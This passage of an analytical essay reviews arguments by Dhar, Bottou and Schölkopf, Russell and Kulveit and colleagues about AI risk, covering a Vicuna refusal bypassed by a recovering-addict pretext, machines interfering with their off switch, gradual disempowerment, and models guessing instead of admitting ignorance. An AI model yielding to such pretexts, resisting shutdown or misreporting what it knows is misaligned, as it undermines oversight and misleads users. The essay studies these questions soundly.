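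*Borges and AI* contains a related argument, based on "The Library of Babel" by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. The story describes a vast library of mostly indecipherable books, where zealots called Purifiers destroy the ones they consider worthless. Bottou and Schölkopf compare the Purifiers with two groups of people. Some want to keep certain ideas out of language models altogether. Many more want to sell a factual service, such as a travel agent that recommends only resorts that exist. Both groups use methods such as training on human feedback to cut off stories the model would otherwise generate.

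These cuts are easy to get around. Bottou and Schölkopf asked the open chatbot Vicuna where someone named Jack could find illegal things, and it refused. When they said that Jack was a recovering addict who needed to know which places in New York to avoid, it listed some. Bottou and Schölkopf suspect that more effective control would require companies to monitor conversations and steer them as they happen. If nearly everyone thinks with the help of these models, whoever steers the conversations gains power over what people think.

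The worry about power is serious whether or not the models understand anything. The claim that alignment damages intelligence is harder to assess. A travel agent needs to invent possible itineraries and also check that the hotels exist, so invention and checking can be useful together. Bottou and Schölkopf partly allow for this. They suggest that people may have to build separate "verification machines" to check the stories, but leave open whether one system could do both jobs.

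### Why Bottou distrusts science fiction

Bottou writes that he began the work in mid-2022 because people were confusing the actual technology with "the AI of our dreams or nightmares". He and Schölkopf compare this confusion to explaining the weather by the moods of the gods. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) similarly complains that scientists who talk earnestly about thinking machines are drawing on their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

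Bottou and Schölkopf's more technical reason is that the training text is full of science fiction, so when a user wonders aloud whether a chatbot is sentient, the likely continuation comes from stories about sentient machines. A chatbot's plea for freedom is therefore very weak evidence that it wants to be free. The same caution should apply to a chatbot's denial that it wants anything.

This is useful advice about evidence, but it doesn't remove the danger. A model with access to a company's servers can continue a story about a rebellious machine by issuing real commands, and the damage will be the same whether or not the model intended it. Russell's argument about the off switch also doesn't depend on a machine becoming conscious and resenting its makers. Bottou and Schölkopf distrust the image of a "paperclip apocalypse", in which a machine destroys everything in pursuit of a trivial goal.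 They ask whether it describes language models well, but they don't show that a goal-pursuing system with a language model inside it would not interfere with its off switch.

### The forecasts and the results of 2026

LeCun's example of the table was the first of these predictions to fail. Language models could answer the question correctly by 2023.

Mathematics has since provided a much harder test. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*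 (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

A program that only matched superficially similar sentences seems unlikely to have done this. Smith could reply that Lean did the part he says computers cannot do for themselves, which is to tell a valid argument from one that merely looks valid. Lean did do the final check, but random candidates would almost never pass it, so the model must have been good at finding steps that would.

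Forecasting is closer to Smith's own subject, because no program can check a prediction in advance. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a separate comparison, found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Programs that could not tell real patterns from coincidences should have done much worse.

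The results are less decisive against LeCun's general claim. Developers now also train their leading models on images and reward them for answers that a computer can verify as correct, so these models no longer learn from words alone. LeCun may still be right about systems trained only on words, but that would offer little reassurance about the models companies are building.

They fit Bottou and Schölkopf's account surprisingly well. One machine proposed a story, and a verification machine checked it. In a 2026 abstract on the New York Academy of Sciences' page *Leon Bottou, PhD*, Bottou listed how a story-continuing machine compares with logic and mathematical reasoning as one of his open questions. The proof suggests that such a machine can go very far in mathematics if something checks its work, though few other fields have a checker as strict as Lean.

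Dhar made a more cautious forecast in March, when he wrote in Psychology Today that theories requiring new concepts are a challenge for AI because they are symbolically and causally complex. A proof of an old conjecture doesn't settle whether he was right, because Bernhard Riemann had already posed the question, and pure mathematics doesn't involve the kind of causes a biologist or an economist has to find. Some evidence also supports Dhar. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Models have apparently not improved as much at judging which research is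 worth doing as they have at proving theorems.

This makes it unsafe to assume that the models could not carry out a long and difficult plan, but it does not show that they are conscious or that they would try to take control.

### How often models guess

Dhar's point about truth has held up better than most of the forecasts, though the figures show that it needs one correction. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions not answered correctly where the model guessed wrong instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives the rate below for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives the other three. The last column shows what each rate would mean for a model that answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly.

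| Model | Share of wrong guesses | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 200 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 16 |

The two highest rates come from models among the strongest available at the time, so greater ability has not made models reliably indicate when they lack an answer. This supports Dhar's warning that there is "no guarantee" of truth.

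But he also told Baker that the machines don't know whether what they produce is true or false, and the low rates make that doubtful. A model that usually declines when it lacks the answer, and still answers many other questions correctly, must have some usable signal of what it knows. The rate alone can mislead, since a model that refused every question would score zero. Even so, the wide differences between models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its model. Artificial Analysis also ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first when it came out, despite its low rate of guessing, which counts against a strong version of the curse of alignment.

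## How people might hand control to machines without a revolt

Dhar worries that machines could take control without a goal or a plan, whereas Russell's robot needs both to keep control by disabling its off switch. Soon after Dhar's book came out, Baker asked him whether people were in danger of creating machines that would control or destroy them. Dhar first said that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the danger is real, while LeCun replies that nobody is designing the machines to be evil and that people will figure it out. Dhar called his own view "Huxleyian" and said that machines "don't have to be evil for them to take over", because people may let them do so little by little.

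The word refers to Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*. In the novel, the state keeps its citizens content with pleasure and a drug called soma, and hardly any want to rebel.

### The machine as gatekeeper

Dhar's main example is applying for a job. Programs screen applicants' CVs and increasingly conduct the interviews too. He used the same example with The Motley Fool (2026), an investment company whose analyst asked whether people would govern AI or be governed by it. Dhar feared that "we are gradually disempowering ourselves in many areas of our life", perhaps without realizing it.

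Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications and a program picks 40 for a manager to read. The manager decides whom to hire and probably feels in charge, but the program has already turned down 1,960 people. If it rejected the best candidate, nobody will find out, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done. The employer notices only the time saved. After a few years, the employer may no longer have enough recruiters to screen applications by hand.

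The employer can still switch the program off and go back to reading CVs, so the example as it stands doesn't show loss of control. The applicants have lost something, but mostly to the employer, and employers threw away CVs unread long before AI. The example supports Dhar's larger fear only if something prevents the employer from going back, and he doesn't explain to either interviewer what that would be.

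### Why nobody might be able to go back

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the title of their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, to mean people losing control step by step as they hand decisions to machines, without a revolt. They observe that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, and a company needs workers and customers. If machines can do the work, much of that pressure to serve people disappears, even if every machine does exactly what its owner tells it.

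Losing control in one area makes it harder to resist losing it in another. A company that replaces its workers with machines has more money to spend on lobbying, and the workers have less to bargain with when they object to the laws it wants. Culture may also change once machines produce most of what people read and watch.

Competition discourages anyone from stopping. A firm that keeps its human recruiters pays more than its rivals do, and a country that slows down may fall behind one that doesn't. Baker raised the race between the United States and China as an obstacle to regulation, and Dhar agreed.

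Dhar mostly fears that people won't notice they are handing over control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice at every step and still continue, because anyone who stops alone loses out. Dhar hopes his book will help to inform the public, which would do a lot to address the first problem but much less to address the second.

*Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that machines will eventually outcompete people at almost everything, but Dhar expects an "impending bifurcation of humanity" in which people who can question a machine's answers become far more capable and people who use it as a crutch decline. He told The Motley Fool that relying on digital maps has made him worse at finding his way, so he now sometimes navigates without them. He thought a world with nothing left for people to do was possible but extreme.

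If he is right, skilled people will keep some bargaining power, even if others do not. But his own forecasts give some reason to doubt this. In 2015 he agreed with Scott Galloway that trading floors would disappear while venture capital and private equity were safe from automation. He told Baker he is no longer sure they are safe.

Losing relative power need not be a disaster. European aristocrats lost much of theirs during the industrial revolution, yet many of their descendants live more comfortably than they did because the whole economy grew. People might live well in an economy run by machines, as pensioners live well without working. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since pensioners can vote and most other voters expect to become pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of power would be worldwide and permanent, and that machines could put the land and energy that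 people need to other uses. They consider extinction a plausible result. This seems the weakest part of their argument, because property rights and welfare laws might outlast the economic need for human workers, but their case that people could lose control doesn't depend on it.

The May 2026 episode with Christakis bears on a smaller version of this question, how machines change the behavior of the people around them. According to the Human Nature Lab summary, "a little artificial noise" might be exactly what people need. This probably refers to an experiment in Shirado and Christakis (2017), *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments*. Each player in a network had to pick a color that none of their neighbors had, while seeing only those neighbors. Groups often got stuck when most players had a color that suited them locally. In some groups,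 the experimenters included three simple programs that occasionally chose at random. When these programs had central positions and behaved only slightly randomly, the groups' median time to a solution fell by 55.6 percent, partly because the people began to play differently with one another.

So machines with no ambitions can change how a group of people behaves, as Dhar fears, though in this case the people were better off for it. Influence disempowers people only when they can no longer reject it, and a color game is too short and simple to test that.

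### What the cost of error allows

Dhar accepts that people can safely delegate some decisions to machines, and his rule about the cost of error is meant to identify which ones. In *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016), he plots decisions on a chart by how predictable they are and how much an error costs. An upward-sloping line, the "automation frontier", separates the decisions ready for machines from the rest. The podcast interview *Thinking with Machines with Vasant Dhar*, about his book, also covered the frontier and a related "trust heat map".

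Dhar told Baker that he relies on trading programs that are right barely half the time. He is more hesitant to rely on a medical program, which might be right 75 or 80 percent of the time, or a driverless car, which might be right 99.999999 percent of the time.

Suppose a correct decision gains *B*, a wrong one loses *C*, and the machine is wrong with probability *p*. Using the machine produces a net gain on average if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pC*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *C*). If gains and losses are equal, the machine must be right more than half the time. If an error loses a million times what a correct decision gains, the machine must be wrong less than about once in a million decisions.

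In trading, repetition can turn a small edge into a nearly certain profit. A trader who makes 10,000 separate one-dollar bets, each with a 52 percent chance of winning a dollar and a 48 percent chance of losing one, gains 4 cents a bet on average, or $400 in all. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is about $100. An overall loss would require a result about four standard deviations below the average, which happens roughly once in 30,000 tries.

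Dhar mentions two conditions for this calculation. He told The Motley Fool that winners and losers must be the same size, and he told Baker that his bets are diversified. If all 10,000 bets depended on the same event, there would be a 48 percent chance of losing the entire $10,000.

Equal size matters even more. Suppose each bet also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss so large that the trader can never bet again.

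| Number of bets | Average gain from the ordinary bets | Chance that the ordinary bets lose money overall | Chance of at least one ruinous loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4 | 31% | 1% |
| 1,000 | $40 | 10% | 10% |
| 10,000 | $400 | 0.003% | 63% |

As a trader makes more bets, ordinary losses become harmless, but a ruinous loss becomes likely. A trader who looked only at the win rate would think the business was steadily improving until such a loss closed it.

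Dhar doesn't apply his rule to human extinction in these interviews, but the same arithmetic applies. No later success can offset extinction, so a good average record doesn't justify running the risk again and again. The rule is harder to use for extinction, however. If the loss is infinite, no chance of error above zero is acceptable, and the rule would forbid almost anything that might conceivably contribute to a catastrophe. If the loss is very large but finite, somebody has to estimate a tiny probability without a record like the thousands of past trades from which Dhar can take his trading error rate.

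### Driverless cars as a test

Driving errors can do serious harm, and driving now has a long record. The 2024 episode with Missy Cummings was also about driving. Cummings was one of the first female fighter pilots in the US Navy and now works at George Mason University. According to the notes in My Podcast Data, she came on to explain "why we need to proceed with caution."

Missy Cummings had already criticized the vision systems of self-driving cars and Tesla's Autopilot in George Mason University's *Missy Cummings* (2023), an interview with the university's president. On The Deep View, another podcast, she discussed *edge cases*, the rare situations a car's training has not prepared it for, and how anyone can check that a car is safe without endangering people. In her article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she argues that these cars replace drivers' mistakes with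 programmers' mistakes. She also describes "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there.

The best-known edge case is probably the accident that led California to ban Cruise's robotaxis. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, which is sensible after most collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet.

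Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) quotes a neurosurgeon who calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough". Because more than 39,000 Americans died in motor vehicle crashes in a year, the surgeon wants the same urgency doctors show when they end a trial early because a treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who writes the blog, thought the surgeon's piece sounded as if Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had paid for it.

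Even so, the surgeon's argument shows that Dhar's rule is incomplete. Anyone applying it also has to compare the harm from a machine's errors with the harm from the errors they replace. Dhar hesitates to trust the car because its errors can kill him, but if he stays out of it, he will probably travel with a human driver, whose errors can kill him too.

Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The analysis is Waymo's own, but it would be hard to produce a gap that large by choosing a flattering comparison group.

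Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so there is less evidence about them. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers. Waymo's fleet had only just reached that mileage.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

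This is the kind of failure Cummings worries about, and it can occur even in a fleet with an excellent average. It also weakens the comparison with Dhar's trades, because the cars' errors are less diversified than his bets. Waymo's cars run on shared software and can all misread a closed road on the same day, whereas when one human driver misreads it, the next may well read it correctly.

Dhar's figure of 99.999999 percent is also less comforting than it looks, because it allows one error in 100 million judgments. A car that made ten judgments a second about its surroundings would make an error after roughly 116 days of continuous driving, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would make one about every three hours. Most of these errors would do no harm, since a car checks the same object many times, but we can't tell much about safety from the figure without knowing how many judgments a trip takes.

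People were still in control of Waymo's cars during the freeway episode. When a state agency gave the order, the cars left the freeways, and the company kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Passengers who needed the freeway could find a human driver. If driverless cars carried nearly everyone and few people still knew how to drive, the same order would bring a city to a halt, and officials would be much more reluctant to give it. Kulveit and colleagues have this sort of dependence in mind, and it could grow even if the cars became safer every year.

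### Restrictions, duties and rights

Dhar told Baker that the people who run AI companies should not be left to govern AI alone, because history gives little reason to expect them to do the right thing. He divides the problem into three questions.

The first question is whether to keep machines out of some parts of life altogether. Dhar would probably forbid a robot from coming to someone's home and arresting them for unpaid taxes, even if it never arrested the wrong person, because he doesn't think people in a free society want to live that way. His cost-of-error rule would not lead to this ban, because it would allow a robot that made no errors.

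Doctors and therapists have a *duty of care*, a legal responsibility to avoid harming the people who depend on them. Dhar says that no such duty exists for AI. He is most concerned about children between 10 and 16 who come to believe that a chatbot cares about them.

Dhar's last question is what rights to give *agents*, AI systems that act on someone's behalf. He imagines a machine that runs a business so well that it keeps running it after the owner dies. Could it sign contracts, or hire and fire the board? The law already grants some rights to corporations, which aren't people either, and Dhar wonders whether that would be a useful model. He also asks, "Can we just turn them off when we want to?" Russell asks whether a machine would let people turn it off. Dhar's example adds the possibility that the law might forbid it even if the machine would allow it.

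Dhar supports a few prohibitions, such as the one on robot arrests, but otherwise prefers liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterward. He thinks bans can stifle innovation, while a credible threat of liability makes companies careful. He leaves open whether existing agencies could do the supervising or governments would need new ones, and whether machines should do some of that work.

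Liability works quite well for driverless cars, because a crash has a victim, a time and a place, and Waymo has the money to pay. But it works badly for catastrophes, because a company worth $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most a hundredth of it. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company far too little reason to be careful, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Somebody would have to prevent such harms with the kind of rule Dhar is reluctant to use.

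It also does little about the danger that worries him most. A job applicant rejected by a program might win a discrimination case if she could prove discrimination, but nobody can sue over a thousand employers each making a reasonable decision to save time. He told The Motley Fool that "the burden really is on the consumer" to use AI wisely. That is good advice for someone deciding whether to let ChatGPT do their homework, but an applicant has no say in whether an employer uses a machine to read her CV.
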